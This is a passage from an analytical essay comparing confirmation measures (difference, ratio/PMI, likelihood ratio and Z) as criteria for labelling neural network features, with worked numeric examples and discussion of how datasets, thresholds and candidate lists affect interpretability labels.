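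Milne's last condition is even harder to accept for labels than for hypotheses, because it requires "dog" and "dog and bicycle" to score equally. Anyone who thinks "dog" is the better label must reject it. The condition is more plausible if the question is how well the presence of something predicts that the feature will fire, since a dog with a bicycle predicts firing exactly as well as a dog does.

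### Additivity and Shannon's average

Arguments for r and for l both use additivity, but they concern different sums. When one signal follows another, d, r and l are all additive in the sense that the increase from the base rate to the final posterior is the increase due to the first signal plus the further increase due to the second.

I. J. Good, a statistician who called l the weight of evidence, valued a stronger property of l, that an independent piece of evidence contributes the same amount whether it comes first or second. Suppose two features each have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0020 for "dog", and fire independently of each other both among dogs and among other inputs. Each firing multiplies the odds of a dog by 396, so each contributes 8.63 bits to l. If the probability of a dog starts at 0.01, the first firing raises it to 0.80 and the second raises it to 0.9994.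 The first and second firings therefore contribute 6.32 and 0.32 bits with r, and 0.79 and 0.20 with d.

A fixed weight for each piece of evidence is useful to someone combining the results of several tests, but the information in a signal does not have to be fixed. On Dretske's definition, it depends on what the receiver already knows. In Shannon's theory, a signal that partly repeats an earlier one adds less information than it would have alone. The second firing mostly repeats the first, so an information theorist would expect it to add little.

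Another form of additivity applies to contents instead of signals, and it does favour r as a measure of information. The information a signal carries about a conjunction is the information it carries about one part, plus what it carries about the other part given the first. In the example where the feature fires on all 20 beagles, it carries 6.32 bits about "dog". Beagles make up 20% of all dogs and 25% of the dogs that set the feature off, so firing carries a further log₂(0.25/0.20) = 0.32 bits about "beagle" given "dog". The total is 6.64 bits, which is the value of r for "beagle".

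The same sum shows why r is unreliable for choosing a label. Firing carries zero bits about an irrelevant bicycle, so "dog and bicycle" has the same total as "dog". That total correctly measures how much information the firing carries about the conjunction. But the label with the largest total isn't necessarily the best description, because adding a detail lowers the total only when the signal counts against that detail.

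The link to Shannon's average, which Scarantino cites in favour of r, also gives r only limited support, because l has an information-theoretic average too. Each input that shows a dog has a likelihood ratio for the feature's response, which is either firing or staying silent. The logarithms of these ratios average 0.80 × 8.63 − 0.20 × 2.32, or about 6.44 bits. This is the relative entropy between the feature's responses to dogs and its responses to everything else, and it measures how easily one can tell the two groups apart from the responses. The link to Shannon's average is therefore a reason to use r only for someone who already wants mutual information rather than this relative entropy. Neither average matters much in confirmation theory, because a scientist with one experimental result wants to know what that result supports.

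### Other arguments for the likelihood ratio

Fitelson argued for l on the grounds that, of the measures philosophers had proposed, only l and its equivalents satisfy both Logicality and the condition that a higher posterior means more support. Crupi and colleagues replied that Z also satisfies both, so l was unique only because nobody had proposed Z as a rival. The argument fails for content even without Z, because Logicality makes nested contents tie.

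José Zalabardo argued for l by eliminating the other three measures he considered. He used George Schlesinger's case of the flawed aircraft and the glider landing to rule out d. He ruled out Nozick's measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, because it can assign less support to a hypothesis with a higher posterior. He ruled out r by requiring that when two hypotheses have equal hit rates for their evidence, the one with the lower false-alarm rate gets more support.

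As Roche explains, David Glass and Mark McCartney noticed a tension between Zalabardo's premises. The aircraft case suggests that a large relative increase matters most, but the condition on false-alarm rates can favour a hypothesis with a smaller relative increase. Glass and McCartney therefore restricted that condition to hypotheses that share the same evidence. Roche found that the condition also needs a hit rate above zero, which is easy to add. His deeper objection is that l does not measure an increase in probability at all. He distinguishes four precise senses of "increase in probability", each based on the distance between the posterior and some other probability of the hypothesis, and argues that l is inadequate on all four.

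Zalabardo's premises are not equally relevant to labelling. The aircraft case compares different evidence for different hypotheses, which a researcher labelling one feature never has to do. The condition that eliminates Nozick's measure compares different signals for one content, and d, r, l and Z all agree on those comparisons. The restricted condition on false-alarm rates does apply, because it compares several candidate contents for one signal. "Dog" and "dog and bicycle" have the same hit rate, and "dog" has the lower false-alarm rate (0.0020 against 0.0096), so the condition requires "dog" to score higher. This is a good reason not to choose labels by r.

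Brössel states a more general principle, a strengthened weak law of likelihood. If one candidate is at least as good as another on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and strictly better on one of them, it must score higher (provided any tied rate is above zero). He lists r, Z and a measure proposed by Halina Mortimer as failing this test. Z fails because it ties "dog" with "dog or bicycle", which have the same false-alarm rate and differ only in hit rate. This principle carries over to content better than the others because it only forbids a tie between two labels when one fits the feature's behaviour better. But both d and l satisfy it, so it doesn't decide between them, and Zalabardo's only reason for preferring l to d was the aircraft example.

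A different argument for l concerns errors in the probabilities. In *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014), Olav Vassend notes that people often interpret the size of the gap between two scores, not just their order. This is safe only if a small error in a probability changes the score by the same amount wherever it occurs. Otherwise, a gap that is meaningful for common hypotheses might be due only to error for rare ones.

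To use this idea, we must define a small error. An error of 0.05 is small for a probability of 0.5 but enormous for one of 0.00001, so Vassend rejects a fixed size. He also rejects an error proportional to the probability *x*, because it could push a probability above 1 and would treat a hypothesis differently from its negation. He settles on an error of *x*(1 − *x*)ε, where ε is a small number. For every such error in the base rate to have the same effect on the score, the score must change with *x* at a rate proportional to 1/[*x*(1 − *x*)], which is the rate at which the log odds, log[*x*/(1 − *x*)], change. The same reasoning applies to the posterior, and the score must be zero when the posterior equals the base rate. The resulting measure is l, the log of the posterior odds minus the log of the prior odds.

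The steps are sound, but the measure comes from the assumption about errors. The same derivation with other assumptions gives other measures.

| Size of a small error in a probability *x* | Resulting measure, with base rate *b* and posterior *p* |
|---|---|
| ε | *p* − *b*, which is d |
| *x*ε | log(*p*/*b*), which is r |
| *x*(1 − *x*)ε | the change in log odds, which is l |
| √[*x*(1 − *x*)] ε | arcsin √*p* − arcsin √*b* |

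Vassend supports his choice partly by noting that *x*(1 − *x*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. But the typical error in an observed frequency is proportional to the square root of the variance, as in the paper's own confidence interval formula. That assumption leads to the measure in the last row, which differs from d, r and l. For the feature with three labels, it gives 0.42 for "beagle", 1.01 for "dog" and 1.02 for "animal".

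The requirement that scores be stable applies to content, because researchers estimate base rates and posteriors from a limited number of inputs. But the choice of measure then depends on where the errors in these estimates come from. Vassend claims only that l is the best candidate if any measure lets us interpret gaps between scores.

### The case for Z

Crupi and colleagues take the idea of extending deductive logic further than Fitelson did. They require a measure to rank every proof above everything short of proof, and also to have exactly the symmetries of deductive logic, treating support and counterevidence separately. "Jack" implies "face card" but not the other way round, so support should not be commutative. "Ace" and "face card" rule each other out, so counterevidence should be commutative. Of the measures they examined, only Z has exactly these symmetries.

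Crupi and colleagues also test the idea on near-certain cases. Suppose one device reports whether a card is an ace and another reports whether it is a face card, each with 95% accuracy. The two positive reports are almost incompatible, and they see no reason why one should count more strongly against the other than the reverse. But on l, the "ace" report counts against the "face card" report by 1.13 bits, compared with 1.00 in the other direction. Z gives −0.47 in both directions.

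They also compared the measures with human judgements from an earlier experiment. An experimenter secretly chose one of two urns, which held 30 black and 10 white balls, and 15 black and 25 white. Each of 26 participants watched ten draws without replacement and judged after each draw how strongly it bore on which urn had been chosen. The average correlation between these judgements and Z was 0.76 for one urn and 0.78 for the other. A rescaled version of l did almost as well, at 0.74 and 0.75, and its difference from Z was not statistically reliable for the first urn. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.59 for d, and 0.49 and 0.51 for the posterior. The participants were judging something other than how probable each urn was. But the experiment used only two mutually exclusive hypotheses, so it offers no evidence about how people would choose between "beagle", "dog" and "animal".

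Half of the case for Z concerns counterevidence, which matters little for labels because a researcher looks for the concept that firing supports most. The other half concerns support, where Z respects contraposition. Since "F implies C" is equivalent to "not C implies not F", firing must support "dog" as much as the absence of a dog supports the absence of firing. This symmetry is attractive in an inductive logic, but for labels it amounts to ranking concepts by false-alarm rate alone, which is why Z ranks "anything but a lighthouse" highly for a feature that never fires on lighthouses.

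### The case for the difference measure

The main argument for d is that it assigns less support to a hypothesis when an irrelevant claim is conjoined to it, preserves the Bayesian reply to the ravens paradox, has only the symmetry that Eells and Fitelson accept, and satisfies Continuity. The objections are the aircraft case and the fact that d can assign only limited support to a hypothesis that was already probable.

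That limit is a defect in an inductive logic, because a proof should count as a proof however probable the hypothesis was to begin with. But it is useful for deciding what a feature represents, because it stops a feature that merely doesn't fire on lighthouses from being labeled "anything but a lighthouse".

The measure d is easier to defend as a measure of content than as a measure of evidence, because the premises most damaging to it in confirmation theory, Logicality and the aircraft case, do not carry over. But that does not make its labels right. For the feature that fires on 80 of 100 dogs and 15 of 900 other animals, d ranks "animal" above "dog", and no principle discussed so far forbids this. Even the strengthened law of likelihood allows either order, because "dog" has a higher hit rate and "animal" has a lower false-alarm rate.

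### Pluralism

James Joyce rejects the assumption, shared by many of these arguments, that there is one correct measure. In an unpublished manuscript quoted by Brössel, he writes that the measures "capture different, but entirely legitimate, concepts of evidence". Brössel finds this the most plausible explanation of his own results. In support, he cites Carnap's observation that scientists have often argued over rival definitions of a term when they were defining different things. But Brössel says pluralists have to show that confirmation theory needs more than one measure, and give a criterion for excluding measures that capture nothing important.

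A bet shows why someone might need both d and r. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a concept applies costs the concept's base rate, which is 0.2 cents for "beagle", 1 cent for "dog" and 10 cents for "animal". A buyer then learns that the feature has fired, but the prices stay the same. If the buyer can have only one ticket, the expected profit is d, which is highest for "animal", at 85 cents. If the buyer can spend a dollar on any one kind of ticket, the expected payout is the ratio whose logarithm is r, which is highest for "beagle", at $100. The two buyers have the same information, and both choose correctly because they face different limits on what they can buy.

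If pluralism is applied to content, the choice of measure depends on what someone wants to do with the signal. For example, they may want to infer the state of the world from it. The posterior matters for this task, but it cannot select a label by itself, because the broadest concept always has the highest posterior. As in the bet, the choice between d and r then depends on whether the person cares about the absolute or the relative gain.

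Predicting the signal from the world is a different task, in which the direction of prediction matters more than the choice between differences and ratios. Mortimer's measure, P(F|C) − P(F), is the hit rate minus the overall firing rate. It is a difference, like d, but it compares probabilities of the signal rather than the content. For a given feature, it therefore ranks labels by hit rate, as r does, and puts "beagle" first. That is the right answer if the question is which concept's presence most reliably makes the feature fire.

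Even if the goal is prediction, the best label depends on what is being predicted. Suppose someone has only the label and must predict, for each of the 10,000 inputs, whether the feature fires. Predicting that it fires on beagles and nothing else gives 80 errors, all missed firings. Predicting that it fires on all dogs gives 40 errors, made up of 20 missed firings and 20 false positives, and predicting that it fires on all animals gives 910. "Dog" is the best label for this task, although "beagle" is best for predicting whether the feature fires when the thing the label names is present.

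Choosing the measure to suit the task partly answers Brössel's demand for a criterion, because a measure is then justified if it helps answer a question that somebody has. Giving "dog" and "dog and bicycle" equal scores is therefore a fault in a measure for choosing descriptions but not in a measure of how well each predicts firing.

Pluralism is a problem for theories on which a signal has one determinate content, because content determines what counts as an error. If the feature represents beagles, 80 of its 100 firings are false alarms. If it represents dogs, 20 are, and if it represents animals, only 5 are. A pluralist who lets the content vary with the task has to say that the same firing, at the same cat, is a mistake for one user of the feature and correct for another. A researcher describing the feature for a particular purpose may accept that, but it is much less acceptable to philosophers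 such as Dretske and Rupert, who want the content of a mental state to be a fact about the creature that has it, regardless of who is studying it.

Such a philosopher could count a content as determinate only when all the legitimate measures select it. A feature that fires only on the 20 beagles and one picture of a car would then have a determinate content, since d, r and l all select "beagle". The feature with three labels would not, unless something other than the probabilities determines which task matters, such as what the rest of the system uses the firing for.

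## How the dataset, threshold and candidate list interact with the measure

Any measure needs counts to produce a score, and those counts depend on which inputs the dataset contains, how high an activation must be to count as firing, and which concepts are candidates. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 19 studies that score labels for parts of neural networks. Besides using different metrics, the studies used different datasets and sources of concept annotations, and some scored whole inputs while others scored single pixels or words.

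### A dataset with more animals

The earlier feature fires on all 20 beagles, 60 of 80 other dogs, 15 of 900 other animals and 5 of 9,000 inputs with no animal. Suppose a second researcher has the same 9,000 inputs with no animal but nine times as many of every kind of animal, so animals make up 50% of the dataset instead of 10%. The network is the same, so the feature fires at the same rate within each group. It now fires on 180 beagles, 540 other dogs, 135 other animals and 5 inputs with no animal.

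| | Beagle | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that show it (of 18,000) | 180 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Firings that fall on it (of 860) | 180 | 720 | 855 |
| r, or PMI, with 10% animals (bits) | **6.64** | 6.32 | 3.25 |
| r, or PMI, with 50% animals (bits) | **4.39** | 4.07 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood ratio with 10% animals | 125 | **396** | 171 |
| Likelihood ratio with 50% animals | 26 | 98 | **171** |
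| d with 10% animals | 0.198 | 0.79 | **0.85** |
| d with 50% animals | 0.199 | **0.787** | 0.494 |

The difference measure has switched from "animal" to "dog", the likelihood ratio has switched from "dog" to "animal", and PMI still picks "beagle".

The likelihood ratio for "animal" is 171 in both datasets because it compares how often the feature fires on animals with how often it fires on everything else, and neither rate depends on how many animals there are. A concept's own base rate never affects its likelihood ratio. But the ratio for "dog" has fallen because the mix of inputs without a dog has changed. Other animals used to make up one in eleven of these inputs and now make up almost half, and the feature fires on them 30 times as often as on inputs with no animal. The false-alarm rate for "dog" has therefore risen from 0.0020 to 0.0082.

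The base rate affects d. In the new dataset, an animal is 50% likely before the feature fires, so d for "animal" cannot exceed 0.5. In the original dataset, firing raised the probability of an animal other than a dog from 0.09 to 0.15. In the new one, it lowers that probability from 0.45 to 0.16, so broadening the label from "dog" to "animal" reduces d.

PMI keeps the same order because the hit rates are the same. All three values have fallen by 2.26 bits because the firing rate has risen from 1% to 4.8%, so PMI scores from different datasets are not comparable. The order can change if the mix within a concept changes. Suppose 9 of the original 900 other animals are foxes and the feature fires on 7 of them, a hit rate of 0.78. PMI ranks "dog", with a hit rate of 0.80, above "fox". Without the beagles, the hit rate for "dog" would be 0.75, and "fox" would rank higher.

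If the share of animals rises from 10%, d switches to "dog" at about 17% and l switches to "animal" at about 28%. Between those points, both measures pick "dog", so whether two measures disagree can depend on the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example of the extreme case, with six pictures that are all of animals. Firing cannot raise the probability of "animal" there, so d and r are zero, and l is undefined because there are no non-animal pictures to compare.

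### Bees and droneflies

If changing the numbers of animals can change the label, a theory of content that uses d or l seems to make content depend on population sizes. Artiga and Sebastián raise this objection with a version of their mimicry case in which a predator's brain state has a 0.6 probability of occurring whether the predator meets a bee or a dronefly. Bees make up 40% of the insects and droneflies 60%, so the state occurs more often with droneflies, although intuitively it represents bees. They complain that on such theories one could change what an animal's mental state represents "by simply killing some bees".

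With these numbers, the state raises the probability of neither insect, because bees and droneflies are the only insects and each sets it off 60% of the time. The example needs a third group, so suppose a predator meets 400 bees, 600 droneflies and 9,000 other insects, and 90 of the others also set off the state.

| | Bee | Dronefly | Bee or dronefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
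| Times the state occurs | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| r (bits) | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Likelihood ratio | 12.8 | 17.1 | 60 |
| d | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Between "bee" and "dronefly", d and l pick "dronefly", but they would pick "bee" if the two populations were swapped. The complaint therefore applies to both measures. It does not apply to r, because killing some bees does not change the chance that a surviving bee will set off the state.

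Rupert can reply that the number of bees is irrelevant to how efficiently a bee causes the state, since his theory uses only hit rates. Usher can say the same about his comparison between contents, but only partly about his comparison between signals. The number of bees doesn't affect which brain state best indicates a bee, but the mix of other insects can.

A drawback of this reply is that neither theory assigns a content when the hit rates are equal, and Rupert still has to accept "dronefly" when droneflies have the higher rate. Population sizes can also affect hit rates over many generations if, as Artiga and Sebastián suggest, the spread of droneflies leads bees to evolve a different appearance.

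Another response is that the state represents anything that looks like a bee. The last column of the table supports this, since "bee or dronefly" scores far higher than the alternatives on d and l. Artiga and Sebastián answer that people can think about bees, not just things that look like bees, even if most of the insects they take for bees are droneflies. But d or l would yield "bee" only if the theorist left the broader concept off the list and bees were the more common insect.

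The objection is weaker against feature labels, which only have to describe how a feature behaves on some set of inputs. But it does mean that a label is incomplete unless the researcher says which inputs. Wilam (2026) similarly holds in *Calibrated concept profiles* that a reading of a neuron counts as a measurement only if the researcher states the population of inputs it is based on.

### How much labels change between datasets

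*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled the same 123 neurons with two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The neurons belonged to a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. The labelling method, NetDissect, gives a neuron the concept whose image regions overlap most with the regions that strongly activate the neuron.

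Of the 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. In other cases only the level of detail changed, such as from "plant" to "potted plant". Some concepts had very different base rates in the two datasets. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The images within a category also differed. Pascal's bedroom pictures tended to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's showed the whole room. Even a measure that depends only on hit rates would be sensitive to such differences within a category.

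Some of these neurons might respond to two unrelated things, with each dataset revealing one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels. However, the two datasets also have different concept lists, which weakens the check. Nine of the 69 neurons get the label "bus" from Pascal but score zero for "bus" on ADE20k. ADE20k seems to use the word "autobus", so they may score zero only because "bus" was not on its list. The study therefore shows the combined effect of changing the images and the concept list.

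Labels can change even when the candidate list stays the same and the new dataset is a random resample of the old one. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 resamples and labelled every neuron on each one. They tested NetDissect and a newer method, CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to judge how well a concept fits an image. The table shows the share of runs that gave a neuron its most frequent label and, in brackets, the number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

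| Network | NetDissect | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% (2.08) | 66.9% (3.11) |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% (1.34) | 51.2% (5.93) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% (6.99) | 53.7% (5.61) |

A resample has nearly the same mix of inputs as the original dataset, so these changes are due to chance and do not include the effect of adding more animals.

Yan and colleagues derive a limit on the error in an estimated hit rate that shrinks as more inputs show the concept, while the limit for the posterior shrinks as the feature fires more often. At 95% confidence, 20 inputs that show beagles guarantee only that the estimated hit rate for "beagle" is within 0.30 of the true rate. At the same confidence, 100 firings guarantee that the estimated posterior of any single label is within 0.14 of its true value, however rare the concept. PMI ranks labels by hit rate, so its ranking is least certain for rare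 concepts.

A label can also be stable under resampling and still be wrong. In the earlier example of 20 breeds with five dogs each, a breed whose dogs all activate the feature by chance has a hit rate of 1 in every resample that includes it, so PMI would still rank it above "dog". Finding the mistake would require pictures of new dogs of that breed.

*Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2012) describes a correction for PMI's tendency to overrate rare events. It multiplies PMI by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the count of the rarer of the two events. For the original dataset of 10,000 inputs, the corrected score is 6.33 for "beagle" and 6.26 for "dog". If the dataset were a tenth of the size, with the same proportions, the scores would be 4.43 and 5.75, and "dog" would have the higher score. The correction reduces the risk of choosing a label from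 too little data, but it also makes the label depend on the size of the dataset.

Wilam measured the effect of the mix more directly, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. Wilam scored how strongly each neuron responds to an element of Python, such as a for loop, compared with the same word used in another role. Software generated the prompts, choosing the surrounding code at the rates found in a large collection of public Python files. Wilam generated the prompts twice to see how much the scores would change by chance. Reweighting the surrounding code to different proportions changed the scores by a median of 2.34 times as much as generating a new set of prompts did. The scores are for finding the neurons that respond to a given concept, and they are not d, r or l, so the result does not show how often a neuron's label would change.

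Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a dataset similar to the network's training data. This is a sensible default for explaining what the network learned, but it is not always possible. For example, OpenCoder's developers did not release its training data, so Wilam had to use public code instead.

### Raising the threshold

Raising the activation threshold means the feature counts as firing on fewer inputs, and a different label may then score highest. Suppose the researcher tries three other thresholds on the original 10,000 inputs and gets these results.

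| Threshold | Firings on beagles, other dogs, other animals, no animal | Top label by r | Top label by l | Top label by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20, 80, 700, 200 | Beagle and dog tie | Animal | Animal |
| Original | 20, 60, 15, 5 | Beagle | Dog | Animal |
| Higher | 18, 30, 1, 1 | Beagle | Dog | Dog |
| Highest | 12, 0, 0, 1 | Beagle | Beagle | Beagle |

In this example, l and d give narrower labels as the threshold rises, and l does so at a lower threshold than d. This happens because beagles tend to activate the feature most strongly, followed by other dogs and then other animals. If the strongest activations came from lighthouses, a higher threshold would favour "lighthouse".

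Researchers often set the threshold as a percentile, so the same rule can give different thresholds on different datasets. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes this method and the simpler one of counting any activation above zero. In the original dataset, the feature fires on 1% of inputs. If the researcher with more animals also takes the top 1%, the feature will fire on 180 inputs. If beagles produce the strongest activations, those inputs will be the 180 beagles, and "beagle" will score higher on d than "dog".

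NetDissect conventionally uses only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, lowered this threshold in steps until it included the top 50%. Across 100 neurons in an image network, lower thresholds produced more labels that named colours and fewer that named objects. La Rosa and colleagues argue that this change is not due to low thresholds favouring concepts that cover large areas of an image, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average.

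La Rosa and colleagues also divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. In layers that set negative activations to zero, lower ranges tended to match general concepts such as "building" and "sky", and higher ones more specific objects. The lowest range usually had labels such as "black or blue or grey", which also appeared in untrained networks and so were not evidence of what the neuron had learned. Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts in the highest range. La Rosa and colleagues found that about 85% did when all the ranges were considered, although they warn that these judgements are subjective.

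The lower activations can't be ignored, because the network uses them. Removing the activations in any one range changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, while removing the usual top 0.5% changed 12.9%.

A single threshold also cannot isolate a concept that produces middling activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Llama language model reading news articles. Core science and technology stories produced typical activations in one neuron, while stories that mixed technology and business produced the highest and stories that touched on sport or world affairs produced the lowest. To isolate the core stories, the firing event would have to be defined as an activation within a range.

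There are few examples, but an experiment supports treating the ranges separately. Suppressing a neuron only within the range for one concept reduced the model's performance on other concepts by up to 25 percentage points less than suppressing the whole neuron did.

### Adding a concept to the list

Adding a concept to the candidate list does not change the other concepts' scores on d, r or l, unlike changing the dataset or threshold. The label changes only if the new concept scores highest.

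Suppose the candidate list contains only "dog" and "animal". In the original dataset, "dog" scores highest on r and l, and "animal" scores highest on d. If we add "beagle", it scores highest on r, but the top candidates on d and l don't change. Now suppose we also add "mammal", the dataset has 400 mammals, including the dogs, and all 95 firings on animals are on mammals. "Mammal" then scores highest on d, with 0.91 compared with 0.85 for "animal", and on l, with a likelihood ratio of 456 compared with 396 for "dog". "Beagle" still scores highest on r because the hit rate for "mammal" is only 0.24.

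Adding finer concepts to the candidate list is especially likely to change the top concept under PMI, because any kind of dog with an above-average hit rate will beat "dog". No broader concept can overtake "beagle" on r here, because no hit rate can exceed 1. But the top concept on d and l can change to a broader one if it covers many of the remaining firings and few other inputs, as "mammal" does.

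Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, set aside the question of which properties can be candidates, because it is a problem for every naturalistic theory of content. A researcher labelling a feature has to answer it, because the labelling method needs a list of candidates. One option is to generate candidates automatically, as Mu and Andreas did by joining the concepts on a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not". In tests by La Rosa and colleagues, formulas with three concepts raised the average overlap between label and activations from 0.05 to 0.08. They note that longer formulas can raise this score artificially, so some of the increase was to be expected.

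A longer list also contains more labels that might score well by chance, so it requires more data for the same guarantee. Under the error limits that Yan and colleagues derive, at 95% confidence, a list of 1,198 concepts requires about 2.3 times as much data as a list of three, and a list of 20,000 words requires about 2.8 times as much. For hit rates, the extra data must be inputs that show each concept, which are hardest to find for the narrow concepts that PMI tends to favour.

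## The measures hidden in methods for labelling network features

Methods for labelling neurons use scores such as precision, intersection over union and mean activation difference, and seldom use the names "difference measure" or "likelihood ratio". Once a researcher has set a threshold for firing, most of these scores depend only on the same two-by-two table of counts as d, r and l, so we can work out which labels they favour.

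### Scores as probabilities

A common way to check a feature's label is to show people the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. If we count the feature as firing only on those top inputs, the share of them that show the concept is the posterior, P(C|F). Another way is to collect or generate inputs that show the concept and measure how often the feature fires on them, which gives the hit rate, P(F|C).

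Many papers call these two quantities "precision" and "recall", but they differ on which is which. Precision is the share of a detector's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, which would make the posterior its precision and the hit rate its recall. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so they call the hit rate "precision" and the posterior "recall". For the feature that fires on 95 of 1,000 animals and on 5 other inputs, the precision of "animal" is 0.95 under the first convention and 0.095 under the second.

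Mean activation difference is the feature's average activation on inputs that show the concept minus its average on inputs that don't. If activations are only on or off, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is the measure Nozick proposed for evidence. It also equals the covariance between firing and the concept, divided by P(C)P(¬C), the variance of the concept. Correlation divides the same covariance by the product of the standard deviations of firing and the concept.

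For a single feature, covariance ranks labels in the same order as d. Covariance, correlation and mean activation difference differ only in how much they boost rare concepts. Covariance gives them no boost, correlation boosts them by dividing by the concept's standard deviation, and mean difference boosts them more by dividing by its variance, which is smaller. In the example with three labels, covariance ranks "animal" highest, correlation ranks "dog" highest, and mean difference ranks "beagle" highest.

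Other scores combine the hit rate and the posterior. With on/off values, cosine similarity is their geometric mean, and the F1-score is their harmonic mean. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs on which the feature fires and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so it ranks labels in the same order as F1.

| Score with on/off activations | Beagle | Dog | Animal |
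|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, P(C\|F) | 0.20 | 0.80 | **0.95** |
| Hit rate, P(F\|C) | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.095 |
| Mean activation difference | **0.99** | 0.80 | 0.094 |
| Correlation | 0.45 | **0.80** | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | **0.80** | 0.30 |
| F1-score | 0.33 | **0.80** | 0.17 |
| IoU | 0.20 | **0.67** | 0.09 |

### Intersection over union

Network Dissection uses intersection over union (IoU) to measure the overlap between the image areas where a neuron is most active and the areas that show each concept. It labels the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU, but Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector for that concept only if the IoU is above 0.04.

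IoU does not measure probability raising. Suppose a concept and a feature each cover 90 of 100 inputs and overlap on 80. Together they cover all 100 inputs, so the IoU is 80/100 = 0.8, which is high. But when the feature fires, the concept's probability is 80/90, or about 0.89, slightly lower than its base rate of 0.90.

The error arises because IoU ignores inputs where the feature does not fire and the concept is absent. If we add 900 such inputs to the dataset, the IoU is still 0.8, but the concept's base rate falls to 0.09, so firing now makes the concept almost ten times as probable.

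This failure matters only when features and concepts are common. IoU cannot exceed the hit rate, because its denominator includes every input that shows the concept. So if the IoU is higher than the feature's firing rate, the hit rate is too, and firing raises the concept's probability. In the example with 100 inputs, the IoU of 0.8 was below the firing rate of 0.9.

In Network Dissection, a neuron fires on the top 0.5% of locations, so the firing rate is 0.005, and the cut-off of 0.04 is eight times as high. Any concept that passes must therefore be at least eight times as probable where the neuron fires as it is overall. (The figure is approximate, because Bau and colleagues score each concept only on images with labels of the same category, where the neuron may fire at a different rate.)

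*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. The high activation threshold partly explains the low cut-off, because it keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of the image area, a neuron that fires on 0.5% of the area cannot score above 0.10, even if it fires only on that concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the area, the neuron cannot reach the 0.04 cut-off.

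But the criticism still applies to concepts that cover little area. If a concept also covers 0.5% of the area, a neuron can reach an IoU of 0.04 with less than 8% of its firing area on the concept. Firing then makes the concept about 15 times as probable, but the label would be misleading because it doesn't fit 92% of the neuron's firing area. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off did not affect how networks ranked. That supports using the cut-off to compare networks, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron's label is right.

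Bau and colleagues also had human raters check their labels for the neurons that people had found interpretable in a scene-recognition network. Raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. This check roughly tests the posterior, so it can catch a label that is wrong or too narrow, but not one that is too broad, since "animal" would pass at least as easily as "dog".

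### PMI and long phrases

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, considered PMI for labelling neurons in networks that read text one character at a time. For each neuron, they found the training sentences with the highest average activation and split them into word parts, words and phrases, which became the candidate labels. They rejected PMI because it always ranked long phrases highest, even in early layers, where each neuron responds to too little text to recognise a long phrase.

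Na and colleagues attribute this to PMI's tendency to give rare items high scores. The problem was so severe because every candidate came from one of the top sentences. A candidate phrase that occurs only once in the training text must therefore occur in one of those sentences, so its hit rate is 1 and no other candidate can score higher. The whole sentence is also a candidate, and it gets the same score if it occurs only once.

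Suppose the training text has 100,000 sentences and we take the neuron's top 10. The word "law" is in 8 of the 10 and in 500 sentences overall, while the phrase "guaranteed under law" is in just one sentence, which is among the 10. The word is 160 times as probable in the top 10 as in the whole text, and the phrase is 10,000 times as probable, so PMI is 7.3 bits for the word and 13.3 for the phrase. But d is about 0.80 for the word and 0.10 for the phrase.

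A version of mean activation difference had the same bias. If a phrase occurs once, the average activation for sentences that contain it is the activation of that one sentence, which is high because the candidate phrases come from the top-activating sentences. Na and colleagues note that a large enough corpus would reduce this error, but they consider such a corpus impractical. More data would not completely solve the problem for PMI, because an irrelevant addition to a label leaves its PMI unchanged in a corpus of any size.

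They also tried replacing a phrase with meaningless characters and measuring how much the activation fell. This favoured long phrases too, because removing "hit the ball" also removes "hit". Finally, they repeated each candidate until it filled a sentence of average length and ranked the candidates by how strongly the neuron responded. This score is closer to a hit rate than to a posterior, because it starts with the concept and measures the response. But the text is artificial, so a phrase's rarity in the training data no longer affects its score.

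### PMI and generic descriptions

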